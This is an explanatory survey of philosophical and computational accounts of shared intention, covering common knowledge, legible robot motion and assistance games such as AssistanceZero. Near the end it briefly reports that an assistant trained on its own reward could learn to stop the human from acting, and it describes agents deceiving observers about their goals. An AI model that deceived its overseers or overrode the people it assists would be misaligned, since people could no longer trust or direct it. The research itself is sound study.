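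Three more conditions describe how these intentions work. Each friend is at least a little disposed to help if the other needs it. Each keeps the intention only while the other does. They respond to each other in ways that serve the walk, unlike two soldiers who respond to each other's moves in a fight to the death.

The last condition is that all of this is common knowledge between them. Friends who share an intention also plan together how to carry it out, so they need to know that they share it. Common knowledge also helps explain how one person can intend something that depends partly on somebody else. Bratman thinks this is possible if it is common knowledge that both friends believe three things: that each intends the walk, that each will go on intending it only while the other does, and that they will walk if, and only if, both intend it. Each friend's intention then leads to the walk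 partly by sustaining the other's.

### Joint commitments and joint goals

Gilbert starts from the fact that if one of two friends walks off without a word, the other has grounds for complaint. *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body* (Blomberg, 2021) describes her view that people share an intention when they have made a joint commitment, which they do by openly expressing their readiness to make it. The commitment is to act as far as possible like a single body with that intention, and it gives each person obligations to the other, which Gilbert doesn't regard as moral. She also thinks a group's attitudes can differ from its members'. For example, a hiring committee may believe that Charlotte is the best candidate even if no member personally thinks so.

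Bratman agrees that partners usually have obligations, but he attributes them to promises and to people relying on one another. He gives the example of two fans of Ayn Rand who sing together after telling each other "no obligations". He also doubts that people who carry out ethnic cleansing together owe it to one another to continue. This second example is a weaker objection to Gilbert than the first, because an obligation that isn't moral needn't lapse when the project is monstrous.

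Blomberg raises a different difficulty. When two people think of themselves as parts of one agent, one can still use the other as a tool. A cook whose oven door won't stay shut could handcuff his partner to it and still think of the two of them as one agent making dinner.

The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast a convoy with ordinary traffic, in which drivers coordinate without being a team. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, had already shown why a convoy needs more than matching individual intentions. Suppose one driver is leading another, who plans to follow until he knows his way home. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way and drive on. The follower can foresee this, so he may be afraid to stop.

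Their solution is a joint persistent goal. Two agents have one if they mutually believe that they both want something they haven't yet achieved, and if each of them then continues to have one of these goals:

- to achieve it
- after privately concluding that they have achieved it or never can, to make that mutually known.

Partners stay jointly committed to a goal until they mutually believe that they have succeeded, that they can't succeed, or that their reason for trying no longer holds. A driver who is following another and recognises his own street therefore has to signal before he turns off. Levesque and colleagues think this need for mutual belief also explains why people say "uh-huh" and "OK" while working together, and why contracts usually specify something that one side can show the other. But they assume that partners can always reach the mutual belief they need, and two generals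 who can communicate only through unreliable messengers could not reach it.

### A partner who quietly changes his mind

Ann and Bob set out to walk to the station together. Halfway there, Bob decides to go to the library instead. The route is the same for another ten minutes, and he says nothing.

On Bratman's account, Ann and Bob's shared intention ended when Bob changed his mind, so Ann is mistaken in thinking they still have one. Bob may be treating her badly, since she is relying on him, but that is a separate moral question.

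On Gilbert's account, Ann and Bob can still share the intention even though Bob is already planning not to play his part. The commitment belongs to both of them and doesn't depend on what Bob personally intends, so he still owes it to Ann to play his part.

Bob no longer wants to reach the station with Ann, and he isn't trying to let her know. The definition of a joint persistent goal requires him either to keep wanting to reach it with her or to try to let her know, until both of them know the status of the goal. Strangely, this implies that they never had a joint persistent goal, even when they set out. If Bob had instead learned that the station was closed, he could have given up on reaching it, but he would have had to tell her.

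An observer predicting which way Bob will turn should follow his present intention, as Bratman does. Gilbert's account better explains why Ann will feel wronged as well as surprised. The joint persistent goal is most useful as a rule for designing machines, since a machine that follows it won't leave its partner guessing. In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe (1997) used this theory to build a working model of teamwork in which members may send messages to reach mutual belief.

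### Whether partners need common knowledge of their aims

The usual argument for Bratman's last condition is that partners lose confidence without it. In an example from *Lucky joint action* (Schönherr 2018), two people each intend that they build a house of cards together, and each knows that the other intends it. But one of them wrongly thinks the other expects him to want to play blackjack. He concludes the other won't bother to start building, so he gives up.

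Blomberg argued in 2016 that such mistakes don't always matter. As Schönherr retells his example, Hector and Celia both intend that they build a tower of blocks, but Hector wrongly thinks Celia believes he only wants to cover the top of each block she puts down. This doesn't discourage him, because building the tower requires him to cover her blocks. They build it together without common knowledge that they both intend to. Blomberg also denies that partners need common knowledge to be jointly responsible for what they do, or to treat each other as more than tools.

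Schönherr goes further and describes joint actions that common knowledge would have prevented. Two people travel by bus from Baltimore to Philadelphia. One intends for them to go on to New York together and the other to Ocean City, and each assumes that the other has the same plan. Either of them would have flown straight to their own destination if they had known the other's plan. They discover the mistake in Philadelphia, after they have already gone there together. Similarly, a woman may go jogging with a man only because she thinks he would carry on in the rain. He wouldn't, but the sun shines and they have a pleasant run.

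One objection comes from Anscombe's question "Why?" If we ask the travellers why they are on the bus, one will say "because we're going to New York" and the other "because we're going to Ocean City", and both answers are false. Schönherr replies that people can act intentionally while giving a false explanation, as when someone carries out an instruction received under hypnosis and then makes up a reason for it. He also points out that "going to Philadelphia" is a true description of what they are doing together.

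That description weakens the case against Bratman. The travellers could have common knowledge that they both intend to go to Philadelphia while knowing nothing of each other's later plans. Bratman already allows partners to act for different reasons, as when two people paint a house together because one dislikes the colour and the other wants to get rid of mildew. So the bus trip shows that partners needn't know all of each other's aims, and that finding out can do harm. The case of Hector and Celia is better evidence that partners can act together without common knowledge of their shared aim.

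### Partners who act at different times

Common knowledge may also be the wrong requirement when partners take turns. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) imagine that General Y lays traps to block an enemy's retreat and has to move on. She leaves a soldier to explain the traps to General Z, who will arrive at noon the next day and doesn't know the enemy is there. At 11:30 she receives a false report of General Z's capture and gives up hope. He arrives, hears about the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy from escaping.

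The generals had "action-stamped" common belief. Each general, when acting, believed that both would do their parts at the proper times, that the other would believe this when acting, and so on. They defeated the enemy together even though there was no moment at which they had common belief in the plan.

Friedenberg and Halpern prove that a group has this kind of belief exactly when no member ever acts without believing that everyone will do their part. To see why, suppose that everyone follows this rule in every situation that anyone considers possible. When General Y lays the traps, she believes that both generals will do their parts. General Z also follows the rule in every situation she considers possible, so she believes that he will have the same belief when he attacks. The same reasoning applies to the situations he considers possible then, and to every further level.

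If partners have to act at the same moment, as when lifting a table, ordinary common belief is necessary. The theorem also concerns agents who are sure of each other, but someone may sensibly lift a table when a partner is only 72% likely to help. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that some kinds of cooperation need less than common belief. They also agree with Blomberg that partners needn't have correct beliefs about each other's intentions. For example, Hector has to believe that Celia will keep adding blocks, whatever she thinks he intends.

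They use an imaginary rescue to show why this matters for machines. A team enters a collapsed building and braces the roof so that a robot can safely remove it. The rescuers expect the robot within three hours, but it takes almost eight to arrive. If the robot were programmed to require common belief, it would not start, because it could not rule out that the rescuers had given up on it. Everyone would wait a week for a heavier machine. A robot that required only action-stamped common belief could begin at once, because the rescuers believed in the plan when they braced the roof.

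### Groups that can't talk openly

Roy and Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Shared intentions, loose groups, and pooled knowledge*, consider groups such as protest movements, which have no formal structure and no reliable, fully open way to communicate. In their main example, two painters work on the same house but can't contact each other. Claire, the forewoman, has told each separately that they belong to a team that she will coordinate. She collects their reports and passes on instructions, and the house gets painted. The three seem to share an intention, although the painters can't have common knowledge of it because every message goes through Claire.

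Roy and Schwenkenbecher think pooled knowledge is enough here. A fact is pooled knowledge in a group if at least one member knows it and the group could work it out by combining what its members know even if no single member knew it. Each painter knows her own intentions, and Claire knows everyone's. Claire must also know that she is in this position. Since she too intends that they paint the house, and only she can see how the plans fit together, she has a strong reason to coordinate the plans and let the painters know she is doing so.

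Groups that succeed by luck don't have pooled knowledge. Suppose many people cut their own carbon emissions, each thinking it unlikely that enough others will do the same, and together they happen to meet a climate target. On some accounts they share an intention, which Roy and Schwenkenbecher don't rule out. But none of them knows enough about the others to adjust a common plan or bargain over who does what.

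Martens and Roelofs (2019), in *Implicit Coordination*, describe groups that fall between a team and a crowd. For example, a few shoppers stop buying a company's products after a report about its bad practices. Others get the impression that people are avoiding the brand and start to avoid it too. The result resembles a boycott, though nobody has called for one.

Claire's team is a weak counterexample to Bratman, who limits his theory to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. He excludes an orchestra with a conductor, for example, and Claire assigns the painters their tasks much as a conductor would. The example shows that a coordinator can make up for a lack of common knowledge, but not that equals without a coordinator could manage without it.

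### What the defenders say

Bratman can also reply that he offered his conditions as sufficient for a shared intention and left open whether people could share one in other ways. None of these cases contradicts the claim that his conditions are sufficient. But if partners can share an intention without common knowledge, the common knowledge condition explains less about what sharing an intention is.

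Other defenders have tried to explain how people get common knowledge. Two people looking at a candle on a table seem to have common knowledge that it is there. Normal eyesight isn't enough to explain this, because they would also need common knowledge that both of them have it. Seemann (2024), in *Joint Attention as the Base of Common Knowledge and Collective Intentionality*, argues that people who look at something together know how to keep doing so, and that if they can talk, they can turn this practical knowledge into common knowledge of where the thing is. Partners can come to know each other's plans in a similar way, by carrying them out and talking about them. This is a plausible account of two people moving a table, but it doesn't cover painters who never meet.

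Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, accepts some of the arguments that ordinary people may not have common knowledge, but keeps the theories that rely on it. He takes those theories to describe ideally rational people, who differ in kind from us, and not to predict what we will do. An observer trying to predict two actual people would therefore need another theory.

### Inferring a partner's goal from one's own

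People who act together have a way of learning each other's goals that an onlooker lacks. Butterfill (2012), in *Interacting Mindreaders*, argues that interacting with someone can greatly narrow down the possible interpretations of what they do. His lecture slides, *Your goal is my goal*, give the example of a tired parent struggling to get a twin pram onto a bus. A stranger takes hold of the front wheels, makes eye contact, raises her eyebrows and smiles. The parent can reason as follows:

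1. She is about to try to do something jointly with me.
2. I have a single goal, and I'm not about to change it.
3. So one of her goals will be my goal, which is to get the pram onto the bus.

The inference is useful only if the parent can accept the first step without knowing the stranger's goal. Butterfill makes this possible by requiring only that the actions making up a joint action have a collective goal. *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia, 2022) explains this idea by comparison with leaves that block a drain together when no single leaf blocks it. Several people's actions can likewise be directed together at one result. This definition doesn't mention anyone's intentions, so the parent can tell from the stranger's signals that a joint action is beginning before knowing what it is for.

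The inference is most useful when an observer can't see how an action would achieve anything, because reasoning about efficiency fails there. Suppose a child wants something she can reach only with an unfamiliar tool. An adult who knows this signals that he will help, then picks up the tool. Because the child knows what she wants, she can work out what he is using the tool for, even if she doesn't know how it works.

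But the conclusion is only as good as the partner's understanding. If the parent has decided to wait for the next bus and is pulling the pram away from the door, the stranger may misunderstand and lift it aboard. Both travellers to Philadelphia could have used this inference, and both would have been wrong. A thief could also smile and take hold of a pram, so these actions don't prove that someone intends to help. Even when the inference is correct, it identifies only one of the partner's goals. The stranger may also want the bus to leave soon.

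### Signals and moves

Siposova, Tomasello and Carpenter (2018), in *Communicative eye contact signals a commitment to cooperate for young children*, asked whether people can commit themselves without words. Children aged 5 to 7 played a Stag Hunt, a game in which players can choose a safe option alone or do better by cooperating, but only if their partner cooperates too. The researchers concluded that communicative eye contact is enough to signal a commitment to children of this age.

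This fits Gilbert's claim that people make a joint commitment by openly expressing their readiness. But a look also helps each player predict what the other will do, and that alone could make cooperation worthwhile, without any obligation. If the partner then lets the child down, a child who took the look as a commitment should object, while one who took it only as a clue should just be surprised.

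Without a signal, partners can still infer a joint goal from each other's moves. In a Bayesian model, each partner works out a joint plan for each possible goal, treats the other's moves as part of one of those plans, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. Suppose Ann and Bob have picked up a table without saying whether it is going to the garden, on the left, or the kitchen, on the right. Ann thinks the two are equally likely. Bob would step left 80% of the time if they were heading for the garden, and 20% of the time if they were heading for the kitchen. He steps left, so Ann now thinks there is an 80% chance they are going to the garden, and she steps left too.

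Bob then takes another step to the left. If Ann treats this as new evidence, her confidence rises to 94%. But Bob may have stumbled the first time and now be following her. They could both end up in the garden, each convinced that the other wanted to go there. To avoid this, Ann has to consider how likely Bob's second step was, given that she had just moved left. If he would have followed her whichever room he had in mind, his second step isn't evidence of where he wants to go, and she should stay at 80%.

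## Acting so that others can see the purpose

Bob could have spared Ann the guesswork about the table by starting with a wide, obvious step towards the garden. He would take that step partly for her benefit, and she could interpret it with that in mind. Someone watching a stranger through a window can't interpret the stranger's movements this way, because the stranger isn't trying to tell anyone anything.

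Plan recognition researchers call the stranger's case keyhole recognition and Bob's case intended recognition. Intended recognition needs an agent that can anticipate what the observer will conclude. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, note that early programs for modelling other agents assumed that those agents behaved in a fixed way. More methods now allow for agents that adapt, and such an agent may also be modelling its observer.

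### Predictable and legible movement

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that predictability and legibility are different properties. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. A robot that always takes the most direct route may therefore be predictable but hard to read. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting. Our friends would expect our diaries to be in our usual scrawl, but we make more effort to write clearly when somebody else has to read our writing.

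If C is the cost of a path, such as its length, their score for predictability is

predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

For legibility, they assume that the observer uses a form of inverse planning. Let V(start) be the cost of the cheapest path from the starting point to a goal, and V(now) the cost of the cheapest path from the present position. Then

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(V(start) − V(now))

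where ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. Legibility is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

legibility(path) = Σ f(t) × P(true goal | path up to t) / Σ f(t)

The weight f(t) can be the time left before the movement ends.

Suppose a hand is reaching for a cup 8 units straight ahead. A second cup stands 6 units to the left of the first, 10 units from the hand. Instead of reaching straight for the first cup, the hand could swing out to the right, 3 units off the straight line at the halfway point, and come back in, following a path 10 units long. If both reaches take the same time and the observer initially considers the cups equally likely, the probability the observer assigns to the correct cup is as follows.

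| Share of the movement seen | Straight reach | Reach that swings right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 62% | 81% |
| A half | 77% | 95% |
| Three quarters | 91% | 96% |

Halfway through the straight reach, the hand is 4 units closer to the correct cup but also 2.8 units closer to the other one. Halfway through the wide reach, it is 3 units closer to the correct cup but only 0.2 units closer to the other. Averaging the three rows with weights of 3, 2 and 1 gives a legibility of 0.72 for the straight reach and 0.88 for the wide one. The straight reach is still more predictable, by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

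Exaggeration doesn't always help. If a hand is reaching for the middle cup in a row of three, the straight path is the most legible, because veering to either side would suggest one of the outer cups.

### What people made of the movements

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some of them imagined the path they expected and rated how well the video matched it, from 1 to 7. Predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher than legible ones on average, but not for HERB, whose legible path matched people's expectations at least as well. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would move, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. A formula for predictability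 works only if it uses the cost function that people expect the robot to minimize, and each of these five seemed to have a different one in mind.

The other participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. This difference and the one for predictability were both statistically significant, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

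Dragan and Srinivasa ran a second experiment to test how far a robot should exaggerate its motion. With two goals, their legibility formula always scores a path higher for bending further from the wrong one, so the highest-scoring path would bend without limit. They therefore capped how inefficient the path could be and varied the cap. Among 297 people watching a dot, legibility rose with the first few increases in the cap and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most extreme path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither object. The formula can't represent that possibility because it divides all the probability between the goals on its list.

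In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that a robot and a person did together. This motion improved performance, and people reported more trust and comfort.

### Legible plans

A plan with several steps can also be more or less legible. Someone making tea can start by filling the kettle, which could just as well be for coffee, or by putting a tea bag in the cup. The clearer order takes no extra effort here, but in other plans it often does.

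In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) find legible plans without building a special planner. An existing planner produces up to 200 different plans for the true goal. For each plan, the program uses a form of goal recognition to calculate what an observer would infer after every step, and averages the results. It then subtracts a penalty for the plan's cost and picks the plan with the highest score.

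The program has to make these inferences using the observer's picture of the task, which may differ from the robot's. In one example, a robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows it on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that the map doesn't show. On the commander's map, a detour around an obstacle could look like a trip to a different room. The robot therefore takes a harder route over some obstacles, which keeps it away from the other rooms the commander might think it is heading for.

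The table compares the chosen plans with the most efficient ones in four of the nine test domains. A legibility of 1.43 means the chosen plan scored 1.43 times as high as the most efficient one, and a length of 1.26 means it was 26% longer.

| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen tasks | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
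| Delivering packages | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, the program sometimes repeats a loop of actions only because doing so raises the score. Dragan and Srinivasa had the same problem with exaggerated paths. There was no gain in intrusion detection when the observer saw every action. The observer in these tests was the program's own model of an observer, so we don't yet know whether people would find the plans clearer.

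### Changing the surroundings

Sometimes the easiest way to make an agent's goals visible is to change its surroundings instead of the agent, which is called goal recognition design. For example, after a gap is cut in the wall of Baker and colleagues' maze, an efficient alien takes a different route to each of the two right-hand goals.

A common measure is the largest number of steps an agent can take, while still acting efficiently, before its goal becomes clear. If the best routes to two airport gates share their first 100 steps, a passenger can walk 100 steps before an observer can tell which gate they are heading for. A barrier that separates the routes after 20 steps reduces the number to 20. A designer would usually want to reduce it without making anyone walk much further.

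Unlike legible movement, this works without the agent's cooperation or even its awareness, but it does require the agent to be efficient. A passenger willing to walk an extra 50 steps can keep their goal ambiguous for longer, whatever barriers are in place.

### Showing and doing

Teaching by demonstration is the strongest case of acting so that others recognise the purpose, since the demonstrator acts mainly so that someone else will learn. Mark Ho and colleagues ran an experiment on this in 2016, which Milli and Dragan (2019) later reanalysed in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. Sixty people moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had squares of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points when stepped on, so there were eight possible combinations. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group also earned money for the points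 of a learner, who would watch their moves and then cross a different grid.

The demonstrators more often visited several safe colours and walked in loops over safe squares. These moves are pointless for someone who only wants to reach the goal, but they show clearly that the squares are safe.

People also seem to do something like this without being told to teach. Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *Help me help you*, had 80 pairs of people move coloured blocks between rooms. One player had a secret goal, such as getting all the blue blocks into room C, and the other could move a block to help or pass. In one layout, starting by moving a blue block into C fitted six of the 48 possible goals, while starting by clearing a green block off a blue one fitted 12. The first player's useful opening moves tended to rule out more goals than useful moves picked at random. Helpers often waited for more evidence,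 passing on more than 40% of their first turns.

The players may not have been trying to inform their helpers, since moving a blue block into room C is also the most obvious way to start. Comparing them with people playing alone would help separate the two explanations.

### Mistaking doing for showing

An observer who believes that an agent is teaching can learn from what the agent doesn't do, but is badly misled if the agent isn't teaching. In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot watches a person walk somewhere and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It knows that the pavement is always allowed, and at first it considers the grass equally likely to be allowed or forbidden.

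When walking on the grass is allowed, someone who is just walking picks grass or pavement at random, while someone who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees the person take the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed then falls from one half to one third if the robot assumes she is just walking, and to zero if it assumes she is teaching. If she is in fact just walking and the grass is allowed, a robot that assumes she is teaching becomes certain of something false.

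To see how much the error lowers the robot's payoff, suppose that taking a shortcut over the grass adds 4 if it's allowed and subtracts 10 if it isn't, and that asking permission subtracts 1. If the robot sees the person take the pavement, it will ask if it assumes she is just walking, and stay off the grass if it assumes she is teaching. If it sees her on the grass, it will take the shortcut under either assumption. The average payoffs under the two assumptions are as follows.

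| | Person is just walking | Person is teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot assumes she is just walking | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Robot assumes she is teaching | 1 | 2 |

Milli and Dragan proved that these four payoffs come in the same order, ties aside, in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. The robot that assumes teaching is the best possible partner for a teacher, so 2 is at least 1.5. Teaching is meant to help the robot that doesn't assume it, so that robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who is just walking, and 1.5 is at least 1.25. The same robot is the best partner for someone who is just walking, so 1.25 is at least 1. Assuming teaching when there is none is therefore worse than missing it when it happens.

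Which robot to build depends partly on how many people teach. In the grass example, the robot that assumes people are teaching does better on average as long as more than a third of them are.

The robot that assumed teaching did better than the other robot with simulated teachers, who followed the model exactly, but not with human teachers. Milli and Dragan had both kinds of robot use the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' participants to infer which colours were safe. With people who were teaching, the robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the other, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. As the theorem predicts, it also did worse with people who weren't teaching than the other robot did with people who were.

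The teaching model better described only 70% of the people whose moves a learner would see. When the researchers simulated that mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. This variation among people explains part of the gap, and Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unknown differences between people and the model.

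Giving the robot a model that predicted people's moves better didn't help. This can happen because predicting actions from goals and inferring goals from actions are different tasks. In a version of an example that Milli and Dragan use in a proof, a man makes tea three times and coffee six times. He fills the kettle first on one of the tea occasions and two of the coffee ones. One observer knows that he starts with the kettle a third of the time whichever drink he wants, so if she considers the drinks equally likely, seeing him fill the kettle first leaves her at 50%. Another observer also considers the drinks equally likely, but wrongly thinks that he starts with the kettle on two thirds of coffee occasions. She predicts his actions less well, but when she sees him start with the kettle she is two thirds sure he wants coffee, which is how often she'll be right. Her error makes up for not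 knowing that he prefers coffee, though correcting the starting probabilities would be a better remedy in this case.

### Assistance games

So far the observer has only had to work out the goal. In an assistance game, it also has to help. Fern and colleagues proposed games of this kind in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define such a game by a set of states, a set of actions for the human and another for the machine, and a reward function

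R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the two actions, and θ (theta) stands for what the human wants. Chance picks θ at the start, and only the human sees it. Both players receive the same reward at every step, and the solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total. It is common knowledge that both players serve θ and that the machine has to learn it.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the human acts as an expert would if nobody were watching. Such behavior can be a poor signal of the human's goal. Suppose Ann bakes two items for a stall and a robot then bakes the rest. The robot considers two cases equally likely. Either a loaf is worth 10 to Ann and a cake nothing, or a loaf is worth 6 and a cake 5. The robot can bake nine loaves, or six loaves and six cakes.

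An expert baking alone would make two loaves in either case, so the robot would learn nothing. On average, a loaf is worth 8 and a cake 2.5, so the robot bakes nine loaves, worth 72, rather than the mixture, worth 63. If Ann's values are really 6 and 5, those nine loaves are worth 54 to her, and her total is 66. If she had made one loaf and one cake instead, she would have lost 1 on her own baking, but the robot could have worked out that she values cakes, because otherwise she would have lost 10 by making one. It would then have baked the mixture, and her total would have been 77.

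### When the shared premise fails

Baking the cake helps Ann only if the robot understands why she baked it. The robot might instead take the cake for a mistake and bake nine loaves anyway. Ann gives up 1 for certain in return for a chance of gaining 12, so she should bake the cake if the chance that the robot will understand is greater than one in twelve. As with lifting the table, how close the two need to be to common knowledge depends on how much they stand to gain or lose.

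It's worse if Ann doesn't know the robot is learning from her. She bakes two loaves because she slightly prefers loaves. The robot reasons that she would have made a cake if cakes were worth anything to her, and becomes certain that they aren't. This is the same mistake as the one about the grass, and because the robot is certain, it has no reason to ask her.

Ann may also doubt that the robot is on her side. If she suspects that it reports to a rival stall, she might bake things she doesn't care about to hide what she values. In the game, neither player ever gains by misleading the other, so a robot that assumes they are playing this game rules out this possibility and learns the wrong values.

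The robot may also have a different goal from the human's. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, since the machine's reward depends on what the human wants and not on her approval. That holds only while they share the reward. In one experiment, they rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, and they warn that an assistant trained this way could learn to stop the human from acting in order to do the work itself. Ann's helpful cake would then give information to a machine that isn't trying to help her.

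### Recent results

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft, a block-building game, in which the human can see a plan of a house and the assistant can't. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Their program, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, then searches through possible futures to choose its own action.

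With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper, much as developers first train chatbots, built about 3%. Sixteen people then built a house alone and with three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it took corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest.

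The researchers tried eight models of the human builder. The two that assumed rationality, in the form of nearly optimal play, were the worst at predicting real players and produced the worst assistants. The model they chose combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people.

AssistanceZero covers only half of the original assistance game, because the assistant learns the best response to a simulated human whose behaviour stays fixed. The two therefore never develop signals together. The assistant resembles Milli and Dragan's safer robot, which assumes that people are simply doing the task. However, half of the recorded sessions included a human helper and may contain some signalling.

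In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let both the human and the assistant learn. In each round, the human sees what is wanted and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. They start without a shared language, so they must work out over many rounds what each action means. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give fast methods for both players that guarantee, in the long run, an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed policies would have received. They also prove that no fast method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false.

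In this method, the human changes policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly, since an assistant can't learn a code that keeps changing. The 63% guarantee is for the worst case, so many pairs should do better. But the theorem assumes the human follows a prescribed algorithm, which people packing boxes or baking for a stall won't do.

### Misleading an observer

An agent that can predict what an observer will conclude can also mislead that observer. Dragan's thesis extends the mathematics of legible motion to deception. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 69 people identified an agent's true aim less reliably when it was hiding that aim than when it was honest, even though they knew it might be deceiving them. Hiding a purpose isn't always hostile, and the paper mentions a crime writer who doesn't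 want to give away the ending.

An observer that assumes the agent wants to be understood is the easiest to fool, because it draws the strongest conclusions from the least evidence. For example, someone could keep the robot off the grass permanently just by letting it see them take the pavement once.
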